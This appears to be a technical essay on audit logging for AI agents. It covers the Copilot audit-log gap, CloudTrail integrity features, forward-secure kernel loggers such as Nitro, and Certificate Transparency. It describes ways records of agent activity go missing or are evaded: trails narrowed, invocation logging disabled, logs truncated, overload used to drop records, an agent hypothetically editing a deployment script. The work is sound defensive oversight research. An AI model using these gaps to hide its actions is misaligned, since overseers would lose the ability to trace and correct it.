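Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails and documents. When an employee asks for a summary of a file, Copilot reads the file, and Microsoft's audit log should record which file it read. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security training firm Pistachio found that Copilot could return a file's contents without the log recording the access. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Korman noticed the problem by chance while testing a product that relied on the log, so the gap could also arise by accident.

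Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) explains that the log did contain an entry for the conversation, but the entry lacked the file's name. Microsoft defines the relevant field as a list of all the resources that Copilot accessed to answer the request, so an empty list implies that Copilot used no files, which is normal for a general question. An investigator couldn't tell the false entry from a true one, and a search for the file's name would have missed it.

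When a person opens a file directly, the log shows a "file accessed" event, but Copilot's reads appear only in the entry for the conversation. Microsoft intended this, and Korman agrees with it because the person didn't open the file. As a result, the only evidence that Copilot had read a file was one field in that entry.

An employee about to join a competitor could have used Copilot to read confidential files without leaving a usable trace. A hospital that relied on the audit log to show who had seen patients' records might have unknowingly given a regulator an incomplete list.

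### Microsoft's response

Korman reported the flaw on 4 July. Copilot's behaviour had changed by 10 July, and Microsoft scheduled the full fix for 17 August. It rated the flaw "important", one level below "critical". When Korman asked for a CVE number, the public identifier that lets customers look up a vulnerability, Microsoft replied that it issues these only when customers have to take action, and that this fix would reach them automatically. Korman pointed out that Microsoft's published policy was different. Microsoft then gave the rating as its reason for not issuing a number. Korman says Microsoft told him on 14 August that it had no plans to notify customers.

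The rating does fit Microsoft's policy, as Korman concedes. But in *Toward greater transparency* (2024), the Microsoft Security Response Center had welcomed new rules for CVE numbers that recommend disclosure if a flaw could cause significant harm, or if anyone besides the supplier needs to act or assess the risk. Microsoft stressed the "or". Customers had nothing to install in this case, but they still needed to assess the risk. For example, a company that had cleared a departing employee on the basis of the log in June had good reason to look again, and only that company could know this.

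Microsoft had also had an earlier warning. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security firm Zenity, described the problem at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, about a year before the fix, according to heise online's *AI assistant*. The same field had already been empty in another part of the product. In early 2024, Microsoft told customers in a notice titled *AccessedResources field populated in Purview for Meeting Copilot Interactions* that entries for Copilot in meetings had not listed any resources, and that they would soon link to the meeting's recording. After the August 2025 fix, Office 365 for IT Pros ran a test and found the file names in the log, although a single test can't rule out other gaps.

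Another gap soon turned up in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. In *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, Knowles (2026) carried out the administrative actions that Microsoft lists as logged and checked for the corresponding entries. Four kinds of action left no entry even after 24 hours: changing how users log in to an agent, changing its conversation logging, sharing it, and publishing a new version. Someone with editing rights could therefore have opened an agent to anonymous users, switched off its conversation log, published the changes and extracted its data from outside, without any of these steps appearing in the audit log.

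Microsoft fixed all four in October 2025. By November, two were missing again, and they still appeared only intermittently when Knowles published her findings in March 2026. Microsoft said it couldn't reproduce the problem. Knowles works for Datadog, which sells monitoring products, but her method is easy to repeat. Her results also show that a customer can't rely on a log indefinitely after testing it once.

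### Recording access where the data is read

Copilot's log could be wrong without anyone tampering with it, and hash chains, signatures and write-once storage would only have preserved the mistake.

It is safer for the system that holds the data to record each access than for the AI application to do so. The application can read a file and fail to report it, because reading and reporting are separate steps in its code. A file store handles every request for its files, so it can write the record first and refuse the request if writing fails. The same reasoning underlies the reference monitor, which every access has to pass through.

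Many AI applications read files under a shared service account, so the file store's log records the application but not the employee. The application has to pass on the employee's identity in a form the store can verify, and the store should record both. Applications also often search an index built from the files instead of opening them. The index contains the same information, so it needs its own access log.

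The file store can't record why the application requested a file or what it told the employee, so the application's log is still useful. If both logs include the same request number, a program can compare them and report every read that appears in only one. Dai and colleagues' second ledger uses the same principle. For Copilot, this comparison would have exposed the missing names on the first day, even if no one knew why they were missing.

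Office 365 for IT Pros cites a law firm's warning that if more complete logs show which files Copilot accessed, the other side in a lawsuit may demand those files, even if Copilot used them only briefly. Some companies may therefore prefer less detailed logs, which is another reason not to let a company under investigation alone decide how much to log.

### CloudTrail's signed digests

Suppose the insurer runs the claims agent on AWS. The insurer keeps customers' documents in S3, Amazon's file storage service, which holds files in containers called buckets. It uses AI models through Bedrock, another Amazon service. CloudTrail, the AWS audit log, records requests to these services. AWS writes the entries, so the record of a file being read comes from the storage service, not the agent.

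To keep a continuing record, the insurer sets up a *trail*, which delivers log files to a bucket. AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* and AWS's *Custom implementations of CloudTrail log file integrity validation* describe how the log files get their protection:

1. CloudTrail computes a hash of every log file it delivers.
2. Every hour, it writes a digest file, which lists the log files delivered in that hour with their hashes. The digest also contains the signature of the previous digest.
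3. CloudTrail combines the digest's end time, storage location and hash with the previous signature, and signs the result. AWS holds the private key, and each Region (a group of data centres) has its own.

To validate the log, a checker starts with the newest digest. The checker confirms that the digest is in the location recorded in it, fetches the matching public key from AWS and verifies the signature. The checker then recomputes the hash of every log file listed in the digest and repeats these steps for each earlier digest until the chain ends.

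For example, an administrator might read a neighbour's claim at 10:20 and want to hide having done so. If they edit the log file, its hash no longer matches the one in the 11:00 digest. If they delete the file, the digest still lists it. Deleting the 11:00 digest doesn't help, because the noon digest refers to it. To hide the access, the administrator would also have to rewrite the noon digest and sign it with a key that only AWS has.

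The administrator could also delete every file from 11:00 onwards, which leaves a shorter but valid chain. This is easy to notice because CloudTrail delivers a digest every hour even if nothing happened, according to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*. An hour can also be missing for innocent reasons, for example a storage error. CloudTrail may then deliver the missing digests late and out of order, and the chain looks broken in the meantime. The checker can look up the trail's last delivery error before concluding that someone deleted files.

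Switching on validation produces the digests, but the insurer still has to check the logs by running AWS's command or writing its own program. AWS's command works only on files in their original location, so an outside auditor with copies needs other software. The auditor also needs the signature of the newest digest, which AWS stores alongside the digest file, so an ordinary copy of the file's contents would lack it. AWS's *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail* explains that validation is on by default for trails created through the AWS website but requires an extra option on the command line.

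### Object Lock and separate log accounts

Digests can reveal that a log file was deleted but can't restore it. CloudTrail stores them in the same bucket as the logs, so someone with full control of the bucket could destroy both. S3 Object Lock, a form of write-once storage, is meant to prevent this. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes.

In *governance mode*, only users with a special permission can delete or overwrite a locked file, and they must explicitly ask to bypass the lock. The AWS website sends that request automatically, so an administrator with the permission can delete a locked log file there as easily as any other file. Governance mode protects mainly against mistakes and against people without the permission.

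In *compliance mode*, no user can delete or overwrite the file before its retention date, not even the root user, who has full control of the AWS account. Nobody can change the mode or shorten the retention period, but users with the right permission can extend it. The only way to delete the file early is to delete the whole AWS account. Because the lock is so strict, it can conflict with the duty to erase personal data.

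A separate option, the *legal hold*, has no end date. It suits a dispute of unknown length, but anyone with permission to place holds can also remove them. If the insurer itself might want to delete the log, extending the retention period in compliance mode is safer.

The lock applies to one version of a file, so people can still upload a new version under the same name. An administrator could upload a fake log file under the real one's name, and anyone who opened the file in the normal way would see the fake. An ordinary delete command also appears to succeed, because S3 hides the file behind a marker while keeping the locked version. The two protections work well together here, because the fake won't match the hash in the digest and the lock preserves the original so it can be recovered.

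The insurer should keep the bucket in a separate AWS account with its own administrators. CloudTrail can deliver logs from several accounts into one bucket, so the people who run the claims agent need no access to the log account. The separate account also deals with the exception in compliance mode, because whoever controlled the agent's account could delete it along with any logs stored there.

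### Delivery delays and the exposure window

CloudTrail delivers log files about five minutes after a request on average, but AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files* says that this time isn't guaranteed. AWS's *Amazon CloudTrail FAQs*, published for its Chinese Regions, gives a more cautious figure of typically within 15 minutes. For the administrator who read the claim at 10:20, the sequence might be:

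| Time | What happens | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 10:20 | The administrator reads the claim | The record exists only inside AWS |
| 10:25 | The log file reaches the bucket | Object Lock prevents deletion |
| 11:00 | The digest arrives | Anyone with access can check the file |

The exposure window is therefore about five minutes on average. The insurer's staff can't edit the record in that time, but they can delay its delivery, for instance by breaking the bucket's permissions. CloudTrail then keeps trying to deliver it for 30 days. The wait until 11:00 delays the check but shouldn't allow a hidden edit, since CloudTrail computes the hash when it delivers the file.

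Five minutes matters little in an investigation, but an agent can make a payment in seconds. A monitoring program that reads delivered log files would detect an improper action only after it had happened, so the payment limit still has to work by itself.

### AI events that AWS records by default

CloudTrail divides events into management events, which mostly concern settings, and data events, which concern the use of data. It records management events by default. Customers have to switch on data events and pay extra for them. The division produces some odd results for AI, as AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*, AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail* and AWS's *Logging data events* show:

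| Event | Recorded by default |
|---|---|
| Someone creates an agent in Bedrock | Yes |
| An application calls a model through the address "bedrock-runtime" | Mostly, but without the text |
| An application calls a model through the address "bedrock-mantle" | No |
| An application runs an agent built in Bedrock | No |
| An agent searches a Bedrock knowledge base | No |
| A guardrail (a content filter) checks a prompt or reply | No |
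| An agent uses a browser, code tool or memory in AgentCore, AWS's platform for agents | No |
| Someone reads, writes or deletes a file in S3 | No |

Even the events marked "yes" appear only in a history of recent activity until the customer sets up a trail.

The last row matters most for the insurer because, without data events, CloudTrail would not record the administrator's access to the neighbour's claim, and the validation would still succeed. Deleting a file from the log bucket is also a data event, so the insurer should turn on data event logging for that bucket too. AWS's *WKLD.07* advises customers to log data events for all buckets with sensitive or business-critical data.

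Recording prompts and replies requires another feature, called model invocation logging. It is off by default and, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, covers only calls through bedrock-runtime. An application that uses bedrock-mantle therefore leaves no record of its model calls by default. Even if the insurer switches on data events, AWS records only that a call took place. To keep the text, the insurer would have to log it in its own software, and that log would have the same weakness as Copilot's.

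Invocation logs also have to go to the account and Region where the model calls take place, so they can't go straight to the separate log account. CloudTrail's digests don't cover them because they aren't CloudTrail log files. The most informative record of what the agent did is therefore less protected than the bare list of its requests. The insurer can copy each file to a locked bucket in the log account as it arrives, but someone who controls the original bucket can change a file before it is copied.

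AWS fills in every field of an invocation record, including the identity that made the call, except for one that holds optional labels supplied by the application, such as a team's name. An investigator shouldn't use these labels to decide who was responsible, because a faulty or malicious application could supply false ones.

AWS doesn't guarantee that CloudTrail records every event it covers, either. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock events* describes delivery from AWS services to CloudTrail as "best effort". The insurer can compare the number of model calls in its own records with the number in CloudTrail, but it first has to filter out the second event that CloudTrail records when a model finishes streaming a reply. Otherwise, it would count those calls twice.

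### Storage for the claims agent

The records take up little space. Suppose the agent handles 2,000 claims a day, with 15 model calls and 10 file reads per claim. An invocation record averages 60 KB, because each call resends the instructions and the claim's documents. AWS's sample CloudTrail entries are a little over 1 KB, so 1.5 KB per entry is a reasonable allowance. The log files shrink to a quarter of their size when compressed, and the insurer keeps them for seven years.

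| | Prompts and replies | CloudTrail events |
|---|---|---|
| Records per day | 30,000 | 50,000 |
| Volume per day, uncompressed | 1.8 GB | 75 MB |
| Volume per year, compressed | 164 GB | 7 GB |
| Volume after seven years | 1,150 GB | 48 GB |

The total is about 1.2 terabytes. At an assumed price of 2p per gigabyte per month, storage would cost about £24 a month by the end of the seventh year, so for text, cost is a poor reason not to keep logs. The digests add almost nothing because there are 8,760 a year for each Region, at a few kilobytes each. These figures leave out the charges for recording data events, and scanned documents or photos could multiply the volume many times.

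### What each party can still do

Suppose the insurer uses all of these protections: data events, a bucket locked in compliance mode in a separate account, daily validation, and prompt copying of the invocation logs.

An outside intruder who takes over the agent's account can't alter or delete log files already delivered. CloudTrail records what the intruder does, but under the identity whose credentials were stolen, so the log may point to an innocent employee. The intruder can also switch off the trail if the stolen credentials allow it. AWS then delivers a final digest, which can cover events up to and including the command to stop logging, so investigators can see when the gap began but not what happened afterwards.

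The administrator of the agent's account has the same options and more time to use them. Narrowing the trail is harder to notice than stopping it. If the administrator removes file reads from the recorded events, the reads no longer appear, but digests still arrive every hour with valid signatures. Someone who looks for the command that narrowed the trail should find it in the log, since CloudTrail uses the old settings until the change has spread, according to AWS's *Managing data consistency in CloudTrail*. The administrator can also delete the configuration for invocation logging, or move the application to bedrock-mantle, where that logging doesn't work.

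The insurer can make this harder by including the trail's settings in its configuration baseline and checking them for drift. AWS also lets a company set rules above its accounts that forbid their administrators to stop or change a trail. The people who manage those rules can still lift them. The log account's administrator can also set a shorter retention period for future files or wait for the old ones to expire. After the retention date, an automatic clean-up rule can delete the files without anyone overriding a lock.

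The claims agent is the easiest of the four to constrain. It doesn't write the CloudTrail log, so it can't leave its own requests out, and the insurer can deny it any permission over trails and log buckets. But CloudTrail covers only requests to AWS. If the agent pays claims through a bank's website or sends letters through another company's email service, CloudTrail doesn't record those actions, and the bank and the email provider have the independent records.

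The insurer has less power to tamper with these logs than with logs on its own machines. It can't forge AWS's signature or shorten a compliance lock, so it can't secretly rewrite an old CloudTrail entry before a court case. It could delete the entire log account, but this would be hard to explain to a judge. It has more freedom beforehand, when it can choose a 30-day retention period or leave invocation logging off. Wrongful refusals would show up mainly in the agent's replies, so a dishonest insurer would gain most from not recording those replies.

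All of this requires customers to trust AWS. AWS creates the events, computes the hashes, holds the private key, supplies the public key and stores the files. If an AWS employee changed an entry before CloudTrail hashed it, validation would still succeed. An auditor who receives each digest and its signature every day could detect AWS rewriting the log later, but not an entry that was already false when CloudTrail hashed it.

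AWS has little reason to falsify an insurer's log, so honest mistakes like Microsoft's are a more realistic worry. The insurer can look for them the way Knowles did. Every hour, a small program could read a dummy claim, call the model and change a harmless setting, then check that all three actions appear in the log with the right details. This would also reveal whether an administrator had set the trail to record fewer events, unless the administrator knew which claim was the dummy and kept logging reads of it.

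## Nitro and logs on a compromised machine

CloudTrail records the claims agent's requests to AWS, but not what the agent does on its own machine, such as running commands or editing files. The machine's operating system can record those actions, but it first stores the log on the same machine, where an intruder who gains root access (full control of the operating system) can edit it. Hoang, Wu and Yuan, in *Faster Yet Safer*, cite a survey in which 87% of respondents called log tampering a top tactic for evading detection.

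### Replacing the key after every entry

Root access also exposes any key on the machine, so ordinary authentication codes don't help. The cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee therefore defined a more modest goal, forward integrity, where an intruder who takes over a machine cannot undetectably alter entries written before the takeover. The machine does this by regularly replacing its key and destroying the old one.

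Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, replace the key after every entry. Their scheme also encrypts the entries. Without the encryption, the machine computes three values for entry n:

- chain value: Y(n) = H( Y(n − 1), content(n) )
- tag: Z(n) = MAC( A(n), Y(n) )
- next key: A(n + 1) = H( A(n) )

H is a hash function and MAC is a message authentication code. Before the log starts, the machine and a trusted auditor share the first key, A1. The three entries from the claims agent's log then look like this:

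| No. | Content | Tag | Key left on the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 agent opens claim 4471 | Z1 = MAC(A1, Y1) | A2 = H(A1) |
| 2 | 09:02 agent pays £18,000 on claim 4471 | Z2 = MAC(A2, Y2) | A3 = H(A2) |
| 3 | 09:05 agent closes claim 4471 | Z3 = MAC(A3, Y3) | A4 = H(A3) |

An intruder who takes over at 09:06 finds only A4. To change £18,000 to £1,800, they would need A2 to compute a new tag for entry 2. But A4 is the hash of the hash of A2, and nobody can feasibly reverse a hash function. The auditor still has A1, so they can compute A2 and A3 and check every tag.

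Anyone who can check the log can also forge it, as with any authentication code, so the insurer shouldn't hold A1 in a dispute. The scheme also depends on the machine destroying its old keys. An administrator with root access when the log starts can copy A1 and rewrite the log months later. Forward integrity therefore protects much better against an outside intruder, or an agent without root access, than against an administrator or the insurer.

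### Entries written after the takeover

Nothing written after the takeover can be trusted. Schneier and Kelsey say that from then on the machine writes whatever the attacker wants. The intruder has A4, so they can add entries 4, 5 and 6 with valid tags that describe an ordinary morning of claims.

The most valuable entries are often the last ones before the takeover, because they show how the intruder got in. The intruder can't forge these entries but can still delete them. No cryptographic method prevents deletion, as Schneier and Kelsey also point out. Prevention requires hardware that can't erase what it has written, and they give a paper printout as an example. A machine with a fast, reliable connection to a trusted machine can send each entry there immediately. Schneier and Kelsey designed their scheme for machines without such a connection.

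### Entries waiting in a queue

A machine can also lose forward integrity by signing its log entries too late. Programs use system calls to ask the operating system to open files, start other programs or send data. When Linux logs a system call, its kernel (the core of the operating system) puts a record in a queue, and a separate program collects it later. This is fast because the program that made the call doesn't have to wait. But if the logger signs records only after collecting them, an intruder who gains root access during this delay, called the exposure window, can alter the queued records without leaving a trace.

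Paccagnella, Liao and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this attack in *Logging to the Danger Zone*. According to Hoang and colleagues, it broke every existing secure logging system for Linux. Some working software is designed to protect log entries only after a delay. Ghaf's *Forward Secure Sealing* describes a system that seals entries at regular intervals, replacing its key as it goes, so an intruder can still alter any entries that have arrived since the last seal.

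The faster an intruder can gain root access, the shorter the window needs to be. In *Sealing the Window*, Mishra and Sekar selected the three fastest of 15 recent, publicly available attacks on Linux. Each took between 8 and 15 milliseconds from its start to shut down the logger. On a busy machine, the standard Linux logger, auditd, had a window of about one to ten seconds.

They found a stranger problem in their own group's earlier logger, which Sekar, Kimm and Aich had presented in *eAudit* as fast and easy to deploy. Its window was about 75 milliseconds on a busy machine but averaged close to ten seconds on an idle one. Each processor core kept its recent records until it handled another system call, and an idle core might not do so for a long time. A test run only under heavy load would have missed this.

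KennyLoggings, the system that Paccagnella and colleagues built in response, signs each record inside the kernel before it enters the queue. An intruder can still delete a waiting record but can no longer change it undetected. To save time, KennyLoggings computes 200,000 keys of 16 bytes each in advance, which leaves 3.2 MB of secrets in memory. Hoang and colleagues consider this a risk because some attacks can infer secrets without root access, using side effects such as the timing of memory access.

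### Deleting the latest entries

Like a plain hash chain, separately signed records are vulnerable to truncation. An intruder can delete the latest records, such as entry 3 in the example, and the rest stay valid.

The auditor can detect this by asking the machine to sign a new message just before the check. A machine that had written only two entries would sign it with A3. The intruder has only A4, so the tag will be wrong. But this works only if the auditor makes the request before every check.

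QuickLog2, designed by Hoang and colleagues, deals with truncation by replacing the separate tags with one running tag for the whole log. Each new entry changes the running tag, and the machine overwrites the previous value. After deleting entry 3, the intruder would need the running tag from just after entry 2, which the machine no longer has.

The disadvantage is that the auditor gets a single yes or no for the entire log, so if someone has changed one entry in ten million, the check fails without showing where. Storing old values of the running tag would help locate the change, but an intruder who can read those values can delete the latest entries and put back an older tag that matches what is left. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, show that KennyLoggings fails their security definition for this reason. Their own system, Nitro, encrypts the old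 tags it stores.

### What Nitro promises

Nitro assumes that an intruder starts without root access and makes system calls to get it. Nitro records those calls. Once the intruder has root access, they can change anything in memory or on disk. The design assumes there is enough time to sign each record immediately before the takeover is complete, but not enough to queue it first. It also assumes that the intruder can't read the kernel's secrets before gaining root access, or recover a key after Nitro has overwritten it.

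Zhao and colleagues define the security goal, which they call forward authenticity, as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a series of log entries.
2. The logger signs them with secrets the attacker doesn't know. It then gives the attacker the final tag, an encrypted copy of every earlier tag, and its current key and secret state.
3. The attacker submits a log and a tag. They win if the tag passes the auditor's check even though at least one of the original entries is missing or different.

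This attacker is stronger than a real one, who can't choose all the entries. However, adding false entries at the end doesn't count as a win, since no logger could prevent it.

The proof shows that an attacker who can't break the cryptographic functions that Nitro uses can do no better than guess a 64-bit tag. A guess succeeds about once in 18 billion billion attempts. The proof doesn't cover attackers outside its assumptions, such as an administrator who had root access from the start.

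### How Nitro computes its tags

Nitro combines tags with XOR, written ⊕, which compares two strings of bits and outputs a 1 wherever they differ. Applying XOR with the same value twice restores the original. For entry n, with key K(n), Nitro updates its running tag T as follows:

T(n) = T(n − 1) ⊕ MAC( K(n), entry(n) )

It also keeps a secret state S(n), from which a function F produces three new values:

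- next state: S(n + 1) = F( S(n), 0 )
- next key: K(n + 1) = F( S(n), 1 )
- mask: X(n) = F( S(n), 2 )

Nitro then overwrites the old state and key. It needs the mask only when it saves a copy of the tag, which it stores as T(n) ⊕ X(n).

Suppose Nitro saves an encrypted copy of T2 after entry 2 of the claims agent's log. At 09:06 the intruder finds T3, K4, S4 and the encrypted copy. To delete entry 3, they need the unencrypted T2. Calculating it from T3 means removing entry 3's contribution, which requires K3. Decrypting the saved copy requires the mask, which came from S2. Nitro has destroyed both K3 and S2.

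The auditor can use the saved copies to work out how much of an altered log is still genuine. If Nitro saves one after every 1,000 entries and someone changes entry 7,450, the copy at 7,000 matches the auditor's calculation and the copy at 8,000 doesn't, so the first 7,000 entries are genuine. However, the intruder can delete the whole log while it is still on the machine, leaving the auditor nothing useful. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest combining Nitro with storage that nobody can overwrite.

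### Signing on each core and writing to disk less often

Nitro is fast partly because each processor core signs its own records. With a single running tag, the cores would have to take turns updating it. The test machine had 36 logical cores, each with its own tag, key and state. The key and state take 32 bytes per core, so Nitro keeps about 1.2 KB of secrets in memory, compared with 3.2 MB for KennyLoggings.

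The drawback is that the tags protect the order of entries only within each core. To order entries across cores, the auditor has to rely on their timestamps. In tests, Zhao and colleagues reconstructed the same causes and effects from these timestamps as from a central log.

Nitro also moves data in batches to reduce the number of transfers. Each core collects its records in a small buffer and passes them to a shared buffer every 200 milliseconds. A program writes the contents of the shared buffer to disk every second. The records are already signed, so an intruder can't change them undetected during this delay. But a record can stay in memory for more than a second, and an intruder who takes over the machine in that time can destroy it before it reaches storage. Mishra and Sekar criticise Nitro for this. Proof that records were deleted is little help to an investigator who needs those records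 to learn how the intruder got in.

Nitro runs entirely on eBPF, a Linux feature that lets users add small programs to the kernel after an automatic safety check, so companies can install it on an ordinary Linux system. The published versions of KennyLoggings and QuickLog2 each need a modified kernel. Mishra and Sekar report that each works with only one kernel version, released in 2018 for KennyLoggings and 2014 for QuickLog2.

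### Nitro's test results

Zhao and colleagues tested Nitro with seven demanding workloads, including a simulated mail server, a web server and a Linux kernel compilation. They also tested it with more realistic workloads, such as browsing with Firefox, running a database and compressing files. Nitro recorded 68 kinds of system call, and they repeated each experiment 30 times.

They report that Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better than existing secure loggers under stress, and 2 to 10 times better on realistic workloads. They measured the extra processor time that logging required. QuickLog2 added between 15.9% and 895.1% to the workload's own processor time, so in the worst case a one-minute job took about ten minutes of processor time. Mishra and Sekar put Nitro's overhead at about 6%.

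The differences in lost records were just as large. With 16 threads running, the loggers failed to save the following shares of their data:

| Workload | QuickLog2 | eAudit with Nitro's signatures | eAudit, unsigned | Nitro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated mail server | 93.9% | 35.7% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Web server | 95.2% | 34.6% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Constant reading and writing | 98.0% | 52.1% | 4.9% | 2.2% |
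| Compiling the Linux kernel | 30.9% | 9.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Across all seven workloads, QuickLog2 lost between 31% and 98% of the data, while Nitro never lost more than 2.2%. Good cryptography isn't enough to prevent data loss. Adding Nitro's signatures to eAudit without changing the rest of eAudit's design increased the loss about 35-fold.

These tests generate a much heavier load than a single claims agent would, since the agent spends most of its time waiting for a model to reply. The KennyLoggings and QuickLog2 papers reported overheads of around 10%, and Mishra and Sekar got similar figures with equally light workloads. At higher loads on eight cores, they measured overheads of about 3,000%. Nitro's speed would therefore matter most to a company running hundreds of agents on one machine.

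Zhao and colleagues also ran two simulated attacks 20 times each. Nitro detected the tampering every time and correctly identified the unaltered entries. For this test, the team had Nitro save an encrypted tag after every entry, so it would locate changes less precisely in normal use.

### Records lost to overload

A log can lose most of its records without any tampering. In the stress tests, auditd, on which QuickLog2 is based, discarded records because it couldn't keep up. If an investigator finds no record of the agent opening a file on such a machine, that is very weak evidence that the agent didn't open it.

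Mishra and Sekar warn that someone without root access could also deliberately cause an overload to hide what they are doing. An agent could cause one by accident if it starts a badly written program that reads thousands of small files per second.

Lost records can also look like tampering. If Nitro drops an entry after signing it, the auditor can't reproduce that core's running tag, and every later check for the core fails. The auditor then has to decide whether someone deleted the entry or Nitro dropped it because the machine was busy. Losing even 0.4% of entries could cause this often.

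Mishra and Sekar's own system, WinSeal, gives each entry a sequence number and a key that belongs to that number. If entry 501 is missing, the auditor can see the gap and still verify entry 502. The insurer can then decide how many missing entries to tolerate before investigating.

Nitro also has a variant, Nitro-R, which drops repeated records before signing when the same process makes the same system call with the same parameters within a second. This removed about 88% of the records in the stress tests and 50% on realistic workloads. Zhao and colleagues recommend ordinary Nitro for financial platforms, which would include the insurer. An investigator may need to know whether an agent made one payment request or five in the same second, and Nitro-R could reduce five identical calls to one.

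### HardLog, OmniLog and NoDrop

Some systems use hardware to prevent an intruder from reaching old records at all.

HardLog (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) stores logs on a separate device, which in the prototype was a small computer connected by USB. The device accepts new records but lets only an authenticated administrator delete old ones. Before a critical event, such as starting a program or changing a user's permissions, the machine waits until the device has all the records so far. Records of other events reach the device within 15 milliseconds. HardLog also avoids the false alarms that tamper-evident loggers can raise after an ordinary crash destroys their latest tags.

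In *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability*, Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) argue that 15 milliseconds is too long, because a simple attack on their machine needed only about 5. Their system, OmniLog, copies every record into protected memory before letting the system call continue. OmniLog guards this memory with software that has more privileges than the operating system and that later saves the records to a protected drive.

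NoDrop uses a feature of Intel processors to isolate the memory that holds the log. It also makes programs wait for the logger, so it loses no records under load.

| System | When a record is safe from deletion | Reported overhead | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HardLog | Before critical events, otherwise within 15 ms | 6.3% on average | An audit device and a modified kernel |
| OmniLog | Before the system call continues | 3.2% on Arm processors, 3.6% on x86 | Privileged software below the operating system, and a protected drive |
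| NoDrop | Before the program continues | Over ten times Nitro's on average | An Intel processor with the right feature |
| Nitro | Once a trusted machine has a copy | About 6% | Ordinary Linux with eBPF |

The overheads come from different tests, so they aren't a reliable way to rank the systems. Nitro's designers reported NoDrop's figure for heavy workloads, while OmniLog's designers reported its low figures for ordinary applications. *The HitchHiker’s Guide to High-Assurance System Observability Protection with Efficient Permission Switches* (2024) proposes a lower-overhead alternative to OmniLog's copying. Its system lets the operating system write records to a memory buffer, then withdraws the operating system's access to the buffer within a fixed time.

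Gandhi and colleagues say OmniLog is easy to deploy because it uses features that common processors already have. That may be true for a company with its own servers, but an insurer that rents virtual machines from a cloud provider usually can't plug in an audit device or install software below the operating system.

For that insurer, sending records quickly to another machine is probably the better choice. WinSeal does this over an encrypted connection to a server that accepts only additions. Mishra and Sekar measured a typical window of less than 1 millisecond on a busy machine and about 4 milliseconds on an idle one, both shorter than the fastest attack they tested. The overhead averaged 9.5%, or 15% with signatures. If the network fails, the records stay on the machine, where an intruder can delete them, though the signatures still reveal the deletion.

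### What system calls reveal about an agent

The big advantage of a system-call log over an agent's own log is that the agent's software doesn't write it. The coding harness SWE-agent left tool calls out of its record, but a working operating-system log would still have recorded their effects on the machine. If the claims agent edited the deployment pipeline's script, the log would show its process opening that file and writing to it. Nitro's list also covers starting programs, deleting files, changing permissions and connecting to other machines.

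However, the log shows much less about what those actions mean. When the agent pays a claim, it opens a connection to the bank and sends data. The program encrypts the data before making the system call, so a payment of £2,000 looks much like one of £200,000 in the log. In the mail server test, Nitro's records averaged 24 bytes, too few to hold the content of a letter or a prompt. If the model runs on a supplier's server, its reasoning and the instructions it received don't appear either.

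The same problem affects tools that run on other machines. If an agent asks an online service to delete a thousand customer records, the local log records only one short message. As with CloudTrail, only the service has the full record.

System-call records identify only a process, so if one process runs several agents, the records have the same problem as a shared service account. An investigator can match system calls to the tool calls in the harness's record by time, but this becomes unreliable if several agents are working in the same second. Giving each agent its own process and user account makes the matching much easier.

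Finally, the log contains only the kinds of system call it is set to record. Gandhi and colleagues compared seven common sets of logging rules with 164 published attacks on the Linux kernel. On average, the best set covered only 15.4% of the system calls in an attack, and five of the seven sets recorded nothing for more than 40% of the attacks. The attacks used 146 different system calls, so Nitro's list of 68 can't cover them all, but it includes the ordinary file and network calls that matter most for monitoring an agent that misbehaves without attacking the kernel.

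Recording more calls takes more storage. If the claims agent's machine made 1,000 recorded calls per second at 24 bytes each, the log would grow by about 2 GB a day, or 760 GB a year before compression. That is more than four times the 171 GB a year the insurer needs for its compressed prompts, replies and CloudTrail events. The storage is still cheap, but few people could find one suspicious file access among 86 million records a day without knowing roughly when it happened.

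## Certificate Transparency and the Agent Flight Recorder

Nitro protects old log entries from an intruder, but not from the insurer, which controls the machine from the start. Customers and courts can rule out a rewritten log only if some of the evidence is stored where the insurer can't change it. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, has worked this way for more than a decade. The Agent Flight Recorder, a research prototype from September 2026, applies the same idea to AI agents.

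### Public logs of certificates

A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate. A certification authority signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the site's address. Browsers trust many of these authorities, and each can issue a certificate for any site. In 2011, hackers used the keys of the Dutch authority DigiNotar to issue hundreds of certificates. This incident led to Certificate Transparency, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025).

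Certificate Transparency helps a site's owner find out when an authority has issued a bad certificate for the site, though it doesn't stop the authority from issuing one. Authorities submit their certificates to public logs, and each log returns a signed timestamp, which is its operator's promise to add the certificate within a set time. Many browsers reject a certificate unless it comes with timestamps from at least two logs, so an authority has to publish its certificates if it wants them to work in those browsers. Site owners can then search the logs for certificates they never asked for.

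A log's operator might also cheat, for example by removing an embarrassing certificate. *RFC 9162*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's specification for version 2.0 of the system, uses a structure called a Merkle tree to let outsiders detect this.

### Merkle trees, inclusion proofs and consistency proofs

A Merkle tree combines hashes in pairs until only one is left. For a log with eight entries, it looks like this:

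```
                  root
             /            \
          1-4              5-8
         /    \           /    \
      1-2      3-4     5-6      7-8
      / \      / \     / \      / \
     1   2    3   4   5   6    7   8
```

The bottom row contains the hashes of the eight entries. Each hash above that row is computed from the two directly below it, so the root depends on every entry. The log's operator regularly signs a *tree head*, which contains the root, the number of entries and the time.

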